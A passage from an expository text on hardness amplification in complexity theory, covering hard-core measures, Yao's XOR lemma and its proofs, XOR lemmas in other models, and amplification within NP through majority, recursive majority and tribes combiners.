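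The density is 2δ instead of δ because of the hinge loss. Suppose we pick a random threshold between −1 and 1 and answer +1 when c(x) is above it. If c(x)·f(x) is 0.4, this rule errs with probability 0.3, half the hinge loss of 0.6. On every input, the error probability is at most half the hinge loss, so some fixed threshold has an error rate of at most half the average loss. If every such rule errs on at least a fraction δ of inputs, the average hinge loss is at least 2δ, and by the theorem there is a measure of density at least 2δ. For circuits, the rule also has to be small, which is possible because a sum of relatively few predictors comes close to the minimum.

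A threshold other than zero can do much better than a plain majority vote. Suppose the majority is right by a wide margin on 85 per cent of inputs and wrong by a tiny margin on the other 15 per cent. Raising the threshold slightly makes the answer −1 on every close vote, and lowering it slightly makes the answer +1. Exactly one of these two rules is wrong on each close vote, and both are right on all other inputs, so one of them errs on at most 7.5 per cent of inputs.

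Adam Kalai, Adam Klivans, Yishay Mansour and Rocco Servedio had used the same relation in 2008 to learn from arbitrary labels with the best possible error, instead of twice that error. Other loss functions correspond to different channels. When the loss is the absolute difference between c(x) and f(x), the weights in M can range from −1 to 1, and a negative weight means the channel flips the label more than half the time.

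### More than two labels

The three descriptions of a hard-core measure are no longer equivalent when there are k > 2 possible labels. The most direct generalisation requires a dense measure on which all k labels look equally likely. Such a measure may not exist even for a hard function. For example, Schapire's function with values 0, 1 and 2 has no such measure, because a predictor can always rule out at least one value.

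A second option is to let the channel replace labels in any way that makes them look uniform. Gopalan and colleagues prove that if f is δ-hard, some channel leaves at least a fraction 4δ/k of the labels unchanged. Replacing every label with a uniformly random one leaves 1/k of them unchanged, so the bound improves on this only when δ is above 1/4.

The most useful generalisation for mildly hard functions changes as many of the true labels as possible while keeping the predictors unable to distinguish the new labels from the true ones. If f is δ-hard and has k possible labels, the new labels can differ from the true ones on at least a fraction kδ/(k − 1) of inputs, which is 2δ for two labels, 1.5δ for three and about 1.1δ for ten. With two labels, reversing every label on a hard-core set gives such a labelling.

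### One channel for several kinds of hardness

Gopalan and colleagues show that one channel is close to the best for a wide range of noise measures, provided that they depend only on the probability that a label is unchanged and never decrease as that probability rises. The channel comes from a calibrated model that also passes a weighted version of the regularity lemma's tests. These conditions are easier to meet than full multicalibration. The model combines on the order of log(k)/ε² functions, each a predictor from the class or a simple correction based on the model's own output.

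Suppose the model gives four labels probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 on some piece of the domain. To make the labels look uniform, the channel has to bring each probability to 0.25. It takes 0.15 from the first label and 0.05 from the second, and gives 0.05 to the third and 0.15 to the fourth. This changes 20 per cent of the labels, the fewest any channel can change. With two labels, the same rule gives the measure from the multicalibration proof, with weight 1 on the less common label and b/(1 − b) on the other, where b is the probability of the less common label.

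The idea of a universal channel came from a similar result by Hu and Vadhan (2025), in *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy*. Data have high pseudoentropy if no efficient test can distinguish them from more random data. Hu and Vadhan found a single function that shows both how hard f is to predict and how random it appears, for many definitions of entropy at once.

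A masking channel keeps the labels of f on the hard-core part and randomizes the rest, so the result looks like pure noise. The pseudoentropy result does the reverse, randomizing the labels on the hard-core part and keeping the others, which gives a function that looks like f. If the measure has density 2δ, small circuits cannot tell f from a function whose values are truly random on a 2δ fraction of the inputs. Even a predictor with unlimited computing power would get that function wrong on a δ fraction of all inputs, on average.

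## Combining independent instances with XOR

A function f with a hard-core set of density 2δ is unpredictable on that small part of its inputs but may be easy on the rest. With δ = 0.05, a small circuit can be right on 95 per cent of inputs. The parity of f on many independent inputs is much harder to predict, because at least one input almost certainly falls in the hard-core set.

### Independent guesses

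Suppose someone guesses the value of f on k inputs, and each guess is wrong with probability δ, independently of the others. Let each right guess count as +1 and each wrong one as −1. The parity of the guesses is right exactly when the product of these values is +1. Each value averages 1 − 2δ, so by independence the product averages (1 − 2δ)^k. This average is the correlation of the guessed parity with the true one, which is the probability that the guessed parity is right minus the probability that it is wrong.

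Cryptographers call this the piling-up lemma. Mitsuru Matsui introduced it in 1993 for linear cryptanalysis, an attack on ciphers that chains together many approximate equations. With δ = 0.05, the correlation is 0.9 for one guess, 0.35 for ten and just under 0.01 for 44, so the guessed parity is right 95, 67.4 and 50.5 per cent of the time. If even one guess is a fair coin toss, its correlation is 0, and so is the correlation of the parity, however good the other guesses are.

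A circuit for the parity need not guess the values separately, because it can compare the instances. *Revisiting the XOR lemma* (Viola, 2026) gives an example with two instances, where the circuit answers 0 if the inputs are equal and tosses a coin otherwise. Its correlation with the parity is 2^−n, although it never tries to compute f. For 40-bit inputs this is less than one in a trillion, but a proof has to bound the correlation of every such strategy, including those that nobody has thought of.

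### Yao's XOR lemma

Akbari (2011), in *Hardness Amplification*, states the lemma as follows. Let f be δ-hard for size s. Then for every k and every ε > 0, a circuit of size s′ predicts the parity of f on k independent instances with probability at most

1/2 + (1 − 2δ)^k/2 + ε/2,

where s′ is s multiplied by a polynomial in ε and δ.

The term (1 − 2δ)^k/2 is the advantage of guessing each instance separately with a circuit that errs on barely more than a fraction δ of inputs. Goyal, Koo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalizing Yao's XOR Lemma from Multicalibration* that the bound is essentially tight if such a circuit exists. The term ε/2 allows for everything else a circuit might do. We can make it as small as we like, but a smaller ε means a smaller s′. With δ = 0.05, k = 44 and ε = 0.01, the bound is just under 51 per cent.

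### The proof through a hard-core set

Let H be a hard-core set of density 2δ, on which no circuit slightly larger than s′ has correlation above ε with f. Suppose that some circuit C of size s′ predicts the parity with correlation above (1 − 2δ)^k + ε. The proof turns C into a circuit slightly larger than s′ that has correlation above ε with f on H, which is a contradiction.

1. Set aside the draws in which no instance lands in H. Each instance misses H with probability 1 − 2δ, so all k miss it with probability (1 − 2δ)^k. Even if C is always right in these cases, they contribute at most (1 − 2δ)^k to its correlation. The other draws must therefore contribute more than ε, so the correlation of C on draws with at least one instance in H is above ε.
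2. Sort these draws by which positions hold an instance from H. With three instances, for example, one group has only the second in H, and another has the first and third. The correlation of C averages above ε over the groups, so it is above ε in at least one of them.
3. Pick one position i whose instance lies in H in that group. Averaged over all choices of the other k − 1 instances, the correlation is above ε, so some particular choice achieves this. Fix the other instances to that choice. The remaining instance x_i is still uniformly distributed on H.
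4. The parity of f on the fixed instances is now a single known bit b. Given an input x from H, run C with x in position i and flip its answer if b is 1. The result equals f(x) exactly when C is right about the parity. This circuit has a correlation above ε with f on H, and it is no larger than C apart from the constants and at most one extra gate. That contradicts the choice of H.

One hard instance is enough, as step 4 shows. Even if the circuit has the values of f on all the other instances built in, it has to predict f(x), because the parity changes whenever f(x) does. The fixed instances and the bit b may be very hard to find, but a circuit can contain them as advice.

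The proof also works for a hard-core measure M. We mark each instance x as hard with probability M(x), independently of the others. An instance is unmarked with probability 1 − 2δ, and a marked instance is distributed according to M, so the four steps still hold.

With δ = 0.05, H contains a tenth of all inputs. On average, 4.4 of 44 instances land in H, and the chance that none does is 0.97 per cent. If the hard-core set had density δ instead, it would contain only a twentieth of the inputs, and all 44 instances would miss it 10.5 per cent of the time. The bound on accuracy would then be 55.2 per cent plus ε/2, and bringing the main term of the correlation below 0.01 would take 90 instances instead of 44.

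The parity bound holds only for circuits small enough that H is hard for them. In Holenstein's version of the hard-core lemma, H is hard for circuits of size about γ²s/n, with γ = ε/2 = 0.005 here. Ignoring constants, if f takes 40-bit inputs and is hard for circuits of a trillion gates, the parity is hard for circuits of about 625,000 gates. If f is hard only for circuits of a billion gates, the bound covers circuits of about 625 gates, which are too small to read all 1,760 bits of the 44 instances.

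### When some parts are harder than others

A small circuit's advantage on the parity of independent instances is at most the best advantage a small circuit can have on the hardest of them, because all the other instances can be fixed. In a course project, Goyal and colleagues combined this bound with the multicalibrated partition and its local hard-core measures. They classify each draw of k instances by the hardest measure that any of the instances falls into, then average the corresponding bounds. Like the partition, their result doesn't assume that f is hard.

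In the earlier example of a partition, one local measure holds 6 per cent of the inputs and limits the advantage to 0.24 percentage points. Another holds 1.6 per cent and limits it to about 2.6 points. With 44 independent instances, at least one falls into the harder measure 93.4 per cent of the time. In another 3.5 per cent of draws, at least one falls into the second measure but none into the harder one. In the remaining 3.1 per cent, no instance falls into either measure, so neither limits the advantage. The average bound on the advantage is about 1.9 points, slightly better than the 2.2 or so obtained by merging the two measures before applying the XOR lemma.

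### What independence contributes

The hard-core proof uses independence in steps 1 and 3. In step 1, independence makes the probability that every instance misses H fall exponentially with k. In step 3, it ensures that x_i remains uniform on H when the other instances are fixed. Either property can fail while the other holds.

Step 1 can fail when the instances are dependent. Suppose that with probability 0.1 all 44 instances come from H, that otherwise all 44 come from outside it, and that the draws within each case are independent. Each instance alone is uniform over all inputs, but all 44 miss H 90 per cent of the time, compared with 0.97 per cent for independent instances. If some small circuit computes f perfectly outside H, it can predict the parity in those cases and guess in the rest, so it is right about 95 per cent of the time, the same as on one instance.

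Step 3 fails if 22 independent inputs are each used twice. At least one instance lands in H about 90 per cent of the time, but the parity is always 0 because each value cancels with its copy. Fixing all the instances but one leaves no uncertainty in the last, because its copy is among those fixed.

If all k instances are the same input, both steps fail. The parity is 0 when k is even and f(x) when k is odd, so it is no harder to compute than f. Full independence is not always necessary, since some carefully designed generators produce dependent instances that still amplify hardness.

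### Levin's proof, one instance at a time

Levin's proof does not use a hard-core set. Goldreich and colleagues present its central step as an "isolation lemma" about the product of two functions, f(y) and P(z), that take values ±1 on independent inputs. If small circuits have correlation at most c₁ with f and at most c₂ with P, the lemma bounds their correlation with f(y)·P(z) by c₁c₂ + ε.

Given a circuit C that predicts the product f(y)·P(z), let T(y) be the average of C(y, z)·P(z) over all z. For any fixed y, building y into C gives a small circuit whose correlation with P is T(y), so T(y) lies between −c₂ and c₂, and T(y)/c₂ lies between −1 and 1. If C has a correlation above c₁c₂ with the product, the average of f(y)·T(y) is above c₁c₂, so T(y)/c₂ has a correlation above c₁ with f.

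For example, suppose the correlation limit is 0.9 for both f and P. The lemma should then limit the correlation with their product to about 0.81. If C had correlation 0.85 with the product, T(y)/0.9 would have correlation 0.944 with f. A circuit that answered +1 or −1 at random with average T(y)/0.9 would be right on 97.2 per cent of inputs, but the limit for f allows at most 95 per cent.

The circuit has to estimate T(y), since computing it exactly would mean going through every z. It contains a fixed list of sample inputs z with their values P(z), runs C on each of them together with y, and averages the results. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 570,000 samples are enough for a single list to keep the error below 0.01 for every 40-bit y. The proof loses circuit size here because the new circuit contains a copy of C for every sample. The instances must also be independent, since the same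 list works for every y only if z has the same distribution whatever y is.

The loss applies only to f, because the circuit for f contains all those copies of C, while the circuit for P is a single copy of C with y built in. To handle k instances, Levin applies the lemma k − 1 times, with P as the parity of the instances already combined and f as the new instance. Each step subtracts only about n gates from the size bound for P, and the circuit for f is always compared with the original hardness assumption. If the full loss applied to both functions, it would multiply with every new instance.

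The error of ε from each step is multiplied by c₁ < 1 in every later step, so the total error is at most ε/(1 − c₁), or 10ε when c₁ is 0.9. The main term is (1 − 2δ)^k, as in the piling-up lemma.

### The route through many answers at once

Goldreich and colleagues' own proof starts from the direct product, a task in which a circuit must give all k values of f correctly. They show that its success probability is at most (1 − δ)^k plus an error term. They then use Goldreich and Levin's theorem that, roughly, if a string of bits is hard to guess as a whole, the parity of a random selection of its bits is hard to predict.

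If a circuit predicts the parity of a randomly selected subset of the k values with advantage q, then its advantage is at least q/2 on at least a fraction q of the k-tuples of instances. For each of these tuples, the Goldreich–Levin method queries the circuit on many subsets and produces a list of about (n/q)² strings, one of which gives the true values. A string picked at random from the list is correct with probability about (q/n)², so the overall chance of getting all k values right is about q³/n². Since this chance can be at most about (1 − δ)^k, q is at most about n^(2/3)·(1 − δ)^(k/3).

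A circuit that predicts the parity of all k values can also be used to predict the parity of a random subset of them. We replace the instances outside the subset with fixed inputs whose values are known, then cancel those values from the circuit's output.

The cube root makes this bound much weaker than the others. The table shows how quickly the main term of the correlation falls for δ = 0.05.

| Proof | Factor per instance | Instances to bring the main term below 0.01 |
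|---|---|---|
| Levin | 0.9 | 44 |
| Hard-core set of density 2δ | 0.9 | 44 |
| Hard-core set of density δ | 0.95 | 90 |
| Direct product | 0.983 | 270, and more to offset the factor n^(2/3) |

When Goldreich and colleagues wrote their survey, the known hard-core sets had density about δ, and they judged Levin's proof quantitatively the strongest. Holenstein later doubled the density, which closed the gap with Levin's proof. In all of these proofs, circuit size shrinks by a factor polynomial in ε/n.

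### Why the size bound shrinks

Impagliazzo ended his 1995 paper by asking why all arguments of this kind trade resources for probability. If f is hard for some amount of resources, one would expect the parity of many copies of f to be hard for the same amount, not a smaller one.

The known proofs all convert a circuit for the parity into a circuit for f that uses many copies of the original, and a smaller initial advantage requires more copies. This also limits how much adding instances can help. Suppose f takes 40-bit inputs and is hard for circuits of a trillion gates, and we want the parity to be hard for circuits of at least 3,000 gates, about enough to read 70 instances. Then ε in Holenstein's formula, ignoring constants, must be at least about 0.0007. The main term, 0.9^k, drops below that at about 70 instances, so further instances hardly improve the bound.

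Goldreich and colleagues conjectured a "dream version" of the lemma, in which the error term is extremely small, for example 2^−n, while the circuit size falls only by a fixed polynomial in n. Steven Rudich showed that no proof that only queries the assumed circuit (a black-box proof) could establish it, but this left open whether it was true. Viola has now shown that the conjecture is false.

His counterexample splits each n-bit input into two halves, x and y, of m = n/2 bits each. It uses a secret pairing π that matches every m-bit string with another, so π(y) = y′ implies π(y′) = y. The function f(x, y) is the parity of the number of positions where x and π(y) are both 1. A counting argument shows that for some π, no circuit of the chosen size has correlation with f above about 2^−m times the logarithm of the number of such circuits.

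A small circuit can predict f(x, y) ⊕ f(x′, y′) with a small advantage without knowing the pairing. It computes the parity of the positions where x and y′ are both 1, computes the same parity for x′ and y, and XORs the two results. With probability 2^−m, y′ is the partner of y. The two parities then equal f(x, y) and f(x′, y′), so the output is correct. Otherwise, the output is uncorrelated with f(x, y) ⊕ f(x′, y′). The circuit's overall correlation is therefore 2^−m.

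With 80-bit inputs and circuits of a thousand gates, the correlation on one instance is at most roughly 10^−8, ignoring constants. Guessing two instances separately would give at most about 10^−16. The circuit that combines the instances needs only about 400 gates and achieves about 10^−12, thousands of times better. Therefore, no proof can entirely remove the loss that Impagliazzo asked about. But the counterexample involves only tiny correlations, so it does not rule out tighter proofs for the moderate values in the running example.

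Viola also found proofs that lose less. The simplest combines two instances and needs only three copies of the circuit. Let C be a circuit for the parity of f on two instances, with answers +1 and −1. For three chosen inputs y₁, y₂ and y₃, the new circuit predicts f(x) by the majority of the three values C(x, yᵢ)·f(yᵢ). Each value equals f(x) when C is correct on (x, yᵢ).

The majority of three such values a, b and c is (a + b + c − abc)/2. If C has correlation ρ with the parity, then a, b and c each have correlation ρ with f(x) on average. For a given x, the product abc averages to T(x)³, where T(x) is the average of C(x, y)·f(y) over y. If no small circuit has correlation above α with f, then T(x) is at most α in absolute value, as in Levin's proof. The majority therefore has correlation at least (3ρ − α³)/2 with f. This correlation can be at most α, so ρ is at most (2α + α³)/3.

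For α = 0.9, this limits the correlation on two instances to 0.843, where separate guessing would give 0.81, and the circuit size falls only by a factor of about three. Applying the argument again to the new function gives 0.76 for four instances, 0.66 for eight and 0.53 for 16, by which point the size has fallen by a factor of about 81. The ideal value for 16 instances is 0.185, so the bound decays more slowly than the ideal in exchange for a small loss in size.

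For small correlations, Viola compares the average of many values C(x, yᵢ)·f(yᵢ) with a random threshold near zero. If no circuit of size s has correlation above α with f, then circuits smaller by a factor of about log(1/α)/α² have correlation at most 3α² with the parity of two instances. Levin's method has to estimate T(x) to within about α², which takes about 1/α⁴ samples, while Viola's only needs the average to fall in a range of width about α. With α = 0.01 and 40-bit inputs, and ignoring constants, Levin's method loses a factor of about four billion in circuit size, and Viola's loses a factor of about 46,000.

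### Models in which the cost grows with k

In some other models of computation, researchers can prove a lower bound for predicting the parity of k instances that is k times the resources needed for one instance, up to constants, rather than slightly less than that amount for one.

One such resource is information. Suppose Alice holds x, Bob holds y, and they exchange messages to compute F(x, y). The information cost of their protocol is how much they learn about each other's inputs. They can compute the parity of F on k independent pairs by solving each instance with error ε/k, so that the total error is at most ε. Sherstov (2026) proves in *Optimal XOR Lemmas for Information Complexity* that for almost every function defined on all input pairs, this method is optimal up to a constant factor. The information cost of the parity is therefore, up to that factor, k times the information cost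 of solving one instance with error ε/k. An earlier bound by Pachara Sawettamalya and Huacheng Yu subtracted a term proportional to the input length, so it was trivial unless the number of instances was large relative to that length.

The exceptions are functions of the form a(x) ⊕ b(y), where ⊕ is XOR. Alice can announce the parity of a(x₁), …, a(x_k) and Bob the parity of b(y₁), …, b(y_k), so two bits are enough for any number of instances.

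Functions defined on only some input pairs have further exceptions. In one example, there are m positions on a circle, and Bob is always either at Alice's position or at the next one. The answer is 1 if Alice is at the last position and Bob is at the first, and 0 otherwise. No function of the form a(x) ⊕ b(y) is correct on every allowed pair, but for any single position, one is correct if we exclude the case where both stand there. When m is much larger than the number of instances k, Alice can name a position that she does not occupy in any instance. With m = 8k, naming it reveals less than one bit of information, and two more bits are then enough to compute the XOR, as before. Sherstov shows that the right measure for such problems is the cost of a protocol in which Alice and Bob each end up with a private bit and the XOR of the two bits is the answer.

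The usual form of the XOR lemma, in which even a tiny advantage requires large resources, is false for information cost, as Sawettamalya and Yu observed. Suppose that with probability 2^(1−k) Alice reveals all her inputs and Bob announces the answer, and that otherwise both use a shared coin toss as their answer. They are right with probability 1/2 + 2^−k. With k = 20 instances and 40-bit inputs, the protocol reveals about 0.0015 bits on average. Information cost is an average over the protocol's coin tosses, so a step that reveals a lot adds almost nothing if it is rare enough. Circuit size, by contrast, includes every gate, however rarely it is needed.

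In query complexity, the resources needed to predict an XOR do grow with the number of instances, as Impagliazzo expected for circuits. The resource is the number of times an algorithm looks at bits of the input, and a quantum algorithm can look at several in superposition. Ben-David and Ebtehaj (2026), in *Distributional Quantum Query Complexity*, prove an XOR lemma for inputs drawn from any fixed distribution. Let q be the number of queries needed to be right 95 per cent of the time on one instance. To predict the parity of k independent instances with a correlation of 0.9^(k/2), an algorithm needs at least about kq/460 queries. With 4,600 instances, it needs at least about ten times as many queries as for one, even for a correlation of about 10^−105. The bound is weaker than the trivial one when k is below 460, and the correlation falls at only half the ideal rate.

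Troy Lee and Jérémie Roland proved an XOR lemma for quantum queries in the worst case, where the algorithm must succeed on every input. This implies that some distribution on k instances is hard, but not that k instances drawn independently from one distribution are hard.

Ben-David and Ebtehaj define a numerical measure of difficulty that bounds the number of queries from above and below, up to factors that depend on the required accuracy. They prove that its value for k instances is exactly k times its value for one, so they do not need to turn an algorithm for the parity into an algorithm for one instance. No comparable measure is known for general circuits, so proofs for circuits have to convert one circuit into another and accept the loss in size.

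## Choosing a combiner when XOR is not available

XOR amplifies hardness quickly, but the parity of several values of f may fall outside the class that f belongs to. The main example is NP, the class of yes/no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a fast algorithm can check. Certifying that the parity of f(x₁) and f(x₂) is 1 requires proving that one answer is "yes" and the other is "no", and nobody knows how to give short certificates for "no" answers in general.

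If f(x₁) is known to be 1, then the parity f(x₁) ⊕ f(x₂) is 1 exactly when f(x₂) is 0. So if f is NP-complete and this parity were also in NP, every no instance of every NP problem would have a short certificate. Most complexity theorists doubt this.

A monotone combiner avoids the problem, because raising one of its inputs from 0 to 1 never lowers its output. For example, certificates for 51 yes answers are enough to certify that the majority of f's values on 101 instances is 1. In *Computational applications of noise sensitivity* (2003), Ryan O'Donnell worked out how much hardness a given combiner produces and used this to amplify hardness within NP.

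### O'Donnell's rule

The rule applies to a function f that is δ-hard and balanced (it takes the values 0 and 1 equally often). We calculate the "expected bias" of a combiner of k values as follows.

1. Mark each of the k positions as uncertain with probability 2δ, independently of the others. Give every other position a known value, 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. Put a fair coin toss in each uncertain position. The bias is the difference between the probabilities that the combiner outputs 1 and 0, ignoring the sign.
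3. Average the bias over all the random choices in step 1.

The accuracy of any small circuit on the combined function is then at most 1/2 plus half the expected bias, plus a small error term. *Using Nondeterminism to Amplify Hardness* (Healy, Vadhan and Viola, 2006) gives an error term of k/s^(1/3) for circuits of about s^(1/3) gates, where s is the size for which f is hard. It guarantees only that the coin probability is between δ and 2δ. *Hardness Amplification within NP* (Shenoy, 2008) allows any probability below 2δ, so the calculations here use 2δ.

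The proof starts from a hard-core set of density 2δ, on which a small circuit cannot tell f(x) from a coin toss. We can replace the values of f on this set with coin tosses, one position at a time, and each replacement barely changes the success rate of any small circuit. After all k replacements, even a predictor with unlimited computing power that knows all the other values and which positions hold coins can only name the more likely output. If that output has bias b, the predictor is right with probability 1/2 + b/2.

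XOR has bias 0 if any of its inputs is a coin and 1 if none is, so its expected bias is (1 − 2δ)^k, the main term of the XOR lemma.

### Majority

With δ = 0.05, each position holds a coin with probability 0.1. For the majority of three values, there are four cases:

- In 72.9 per cent of draws there are no coins, and the bias is 1.
- In 24.3 per cent there is one coin. It matters only if the two known values differ, which happens half the time, so the bias averages 1/2.
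- In 2.7 per cent there are two coins. The known value wins unless both coins go against it, so the bias is 1/2.
- In 0.1 per cent all three are coins, and the bias is 0.

The expected bias is 0.729 + 0.1215 + 0.0135 = 0.864, so accuracy is at most 93.2 per cent. The limit is 95 per cent for one instance and 86.5 per cent for the XOR of three.

Adding more instances helps little. With δ = 0.05, about 900 of 1,000 instances have known values and 100 are coins. The known values typically produce a lead of about 30 and the coins a lead of about 10, so the coins change the outcome only when the known values are nearly tied. As the number of instances grows, the error rate of the best predictor tends to arcsin(√(2δ))/π. For δ = 0.05 this is 10.2 per cent, so majority over a large number of instances only about doubles the guaranteed hardness.

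For small δ, the formula is close to 0.45·√δ. A function with δ = 0.0001 reaches a hardness of about 0.0045, which is 45 times higher but still far from the one half that XOR approaches.

### Noise sensitivity

The expected bias can be hard to calculate directly. O'Donnell instead flips each of the combiner's inputs with probability δ and considers the probability that the output changes, which he calls the noise sensitivity. The noise stability is the probability that the output stays the same minus the probability that it changes.

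We can relate the expected bias to the noise stability by fixing the known values and tossing all the coins twice. Each position holds a coin with probability 2δ, and two tosses of a coin differ half the time, so each position changes with probability δ. If the output has bias b given the known values, the two outputs agree with probability (1 + b²)/2, so the noise stability is the average of b². Since b is at most 1, its average is at least the noise stability, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most the square root of the noise stability. For the majority of three, the noise stability is 0.857, so the expected bias of 0.864 is near the lower end of this range.

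A good hardness amplifier must therefore be sensitive to noise. Parity is extremely sensitive, since flipping any one value changes the output. Majority, by contrast, is essentially the most stable of the balanced combiners in which no single input has much influence, a result known as the "Majority Is Stablest" theorem.

### Recursive majority and tribes

A monotone combiner can do much better than a plain majority. Recursive majority takes the majority of three values, then the majority of three such results, and so on. If we flip each value with probability 5 per cent, the majority of three changes 7.1 per cent of the time. This becomes the flip probability for the next level, where the output changes 10.0 per cent of the time. The output changes 27.4 per cent of the time after six levels, with 729 instances, and 35.8 per cent after eight levels, with 6,561 instances. Healy and colleagues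 use the general form of this calculation, which works because majority outputs 0 and 1 equally often.

While the noise is small, each level multiplies it by about 1.5, so a number of levels proportional to log(1/δ) is enough to raise a tiny δ to a constant. Recursive majority improves more slowly once the noise is large, because each extra level triples the number of instances k but lowers the noise stability by only about a quarter. The square root of the stability therefore falls roughly as k^(−0.13), which matches the exponent Shenoy gives for this combiner.

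The tribes function, which Michael Ben-Or and Nati Linial introduced, does better at this stage. It divides the instances into groups called tribes and outputs 1 if every value in at least one tribe is 1. With 709 tribes of ten, the output is 1 almost exactly half the time. If each value flips with probability 5 per cent, a tribe whose values are all 1 stays that way 60 per cent of the time, so tribes is not very sensitive to small noise. But if each value flips with probability 27.4 per cent, it stays that way only 4 per cent of the time. It therefore makes sense to use recursive majority first and feed its results into tribes, as O'Donnell did.

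The table shows the limits on accuracy for δ = 0.05, without the error term. The limits for recursive majority and tribes come from the square root of the noise stability, so the true limits may be lower.

| Combiner | Instances | Accuracy of any small circuit, at most |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 95% |
| Majority | 3 | 93.2% |
| Majority | very many | 89.8% |
| Tribes | 7,090 | 85.9% |
| Recursive majority | 6,561 | 76.7% |
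| Recursive majority, then tribes | about 5.2 million | 58.4% |
| XOR | 3 | 86.5% |
| XOR | 44 | 50.5% |

The error term is a further disadvantage of large combiners. Keeping k/s^(1/3) below 0.01 requires f to be hard for circuits of about 85 billion gates when k is 44, and about 3 × 10^17 gates when k is 6,561.

### Why a good vote is a poor amplifier of hardness

Majority works well in boosting because a minority of wrong answers does not change the outcome. The same stability makes it a poor combiner for hardness amplification, where the votes are the values of f on different inputs. A predictor can be wrong about, or not know, a minority of those values and still get the majority right.

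Good performance on repeated predictions for one input is therefore not a good reason to choose a combiner for many inputs. The expected bias depends only on δ and the combiner, so we can check any proposed combiner by simulating the marks and coin tosses to estimate this bias, without knowing anything else about f.

### How far amplification within NP has gone

O'Donnell showed that if NP contains a balanced function that every polynomial-size circuit gets wrong on at least 1/poly(n) of the inputs, then NP also contains a function on which no such circuit has an advantage above about 1/√n. Here n is each function's own input length. He also showed that no monotone combination of independent instances can always bring the advantage below about 1/n.

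This limit exists because the output of a monotone combiner is correlated with its individual inputs. The majority of three values agrees with the first value 75 per cent of the time. For tribes with 7,090 instances, the output agrees with any one value only about 50.05 per cent of the time. Even when each correlation is this small, a theorem by Jeff Kahn, Gil Kalai and Nati Linial implies that together they keep the noise stability of a monotone combiner of k values above roughly log²k/k. The combined function has at least k input bits, which gives the limit of about 1/n. Parity avoids this limit because its output is uncorrelated with any single input.

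Healy and colleagues got past the limit in two steps. First, they generated the k instances from a short random seed instead of drawing them independently, so k could be much larger than the input length of the new function. This alone reduces the advantage to 1/n^c for any constant c. Reducing it further requires k to grow faster than any polynomial, and then no fast algorithm can evaluate f on all the instances. The second step uses the fact that a certificate for tribes has to cover only one tribe. With about a trillion instances, a tribe has about 35 members, so 35 certificates for f are enough to prove that the output is 1.

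If f is hard for circuits of size 2^Ω(n), their construction gives a function in NP on which circuits of size 2^Ω(√n) have an advantage of at most 1/2^Ω(√n). The square root appears because the seed has about n² bits. *The Complexity of Black-Box Hardness Amplification* (Wu, 2007) improved the exponent from √n to n^(2/3). Shenoy explains that this version uses a generator with a seed of about n^(3/2) bits. Versions of the XOR lemma that also save randomness reach 2^Ω(n), but they do not keep the function in NP.

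### What stands in the way of more

Monotone combiners, unlike XOR, rely heavily on the assumption that f is balanced. Suppose f is 1 on 60 per cent of inputs. The tribes function with 709 tribes of ten is then 1 about 98.6 per cent of the time, so a circuit that always answers 1 is right equally often.

If we know how often f is 1, we can balance it. Suppose f is 1 on 30 per cent of inputs. We add an input bit and define a new function that equals f when the bit is 0 and, when the bit is 1, outputs 1 on exactly a fixed, easily recognised 70 per cent of the strings. The new function is 1 exactly half the time and at least half as hard as f. A circuit can have the 30 per cent figure built in as advice, but an ordinary NP algorithm may have no way to find it. Healy and colleagues proved that a monotone black-box construction cannot reduce the advantage below about β/8 if it has to work for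 every function whose frequencies of 0 and 1 differ by up to β. For functions that might be split 54 to 46, β is 0.08 and the limit is about 0.01.

They also showed that constructions of this kind cannot avoid using certificates. If each value of the new function is a monotone combination of at most k values of f, a black-box proof cannot bring the advantage below about 1/k, even if the instances come from a short seed. If a polynomial-time algorithm for the new function has to evaluate f on every instance it uses, such a proof can therefore bring the advantage down only to an inverse polynomial.

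These results all concern circuits, and the known bounds for uniform algorithms are weaker. *Uniform hardness amplification in NP via monotone codes* encodes the table of f's values with an error-correcting code in which every output bit is a monotone function of the input bits. Its efficiently decodable code, based on majority, raises the hardness from inverse polynomial only to a constant. Trevisan (2004), in *On Uniform Amplification of Hardness in NP*, amplified further. He proved that if some problem in NP is mildly hard for efficient uniform algorithms, then NP contains a problem that no such algorithm solves with accuracy 1/2 + 1/(log n)^α, where α is a positive constant. Wu traces the gap between this and the results for circuits to the hard-core lemma, whose proof needs a number of advice bits that grows as the inverse square of the target advantage.

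## Requiring every answer to be right, and doing it with uniform algorithms

XOR, majority and tribes all reduce the k values of f to one bit. The direct product, used above to derive the XOR lemma, outputs all k values. Because its output is not a yes/no answer, it does not by itself give a hard problem in NP. But the list of k answers contains much more information than one bit, and a uniform algorithm can use that information in place of advice.

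### How often a solver can get everything right

The direct product theorem limits a small circuit's chance of getting all k values of a δ-hard function right to (1 − δ)^k plus a small error term. For δ = 0.05 and k = 44, the main term is 10.5 per cent. A solver can reach it by taking a circuit that errs on 5 per cent of inputs and running it separately on each instance.

The rate follows from the hard-core set of density 2δ. An instance lies outside the set with probability 1 − 2δ, and there the solver may always be right. It lies inside with probability 2δ, and there a small circuit is right about half the time. The chance of success per instance is therefore at most about 1 − 2δ + δ = 1 − δ. A hard instance only halves the chance of getting every value right, so for δ = 0.05 it takes 90 instances to bring that chance below 0.01, compared with 44 to bring the correlation with the parity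 below 0.01.

A solver that considers all the instances together might do better by bunching its errors. If it is right on each of two instances 95 per cent of the time and its errors always coincide, it gets both right 95 per cent of the time, compared with 90.25 per cent if the errors were independent. By the theorem, small circuits cannot do this to any useful extent, and the case of two instances shows why.

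Suppose no small circuit is right on more than 95 per cent of single inputs, but some small circuit C gets both values of a random pair right 93 per cent of the time. For every first input x, C gets the second value right at most 95 per cent of the time, since otherwise building x into C would give a small circuit that breaks the 95 per cent limit. To find the value at an unknown x, we pair it with random second inputs whose values we know and run C until its second answer is right. Averaged over x, its first answer is then right with probability at least 0.93/0.95, or about 97.9 per cent, which again contradicts the limit.

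Adding instances one at a time extends the argument to any k. The error term appears because the new circuit can try only a limited number of second inputs. Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and colleagues (2008), in *Uniform Direct-Product Theorems*, note that all the classical proofs rely on the same fact. A solver that beats (1 − δ)^k must be right in some position more often when it is right in the others, so its performance on known instances shows when to trust it on an unknown one.

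### Why a uniform algorithm has to return a list

The values of f on the known instances are advice, and a uniform algorithm given only the solver has no obvious way to get them.

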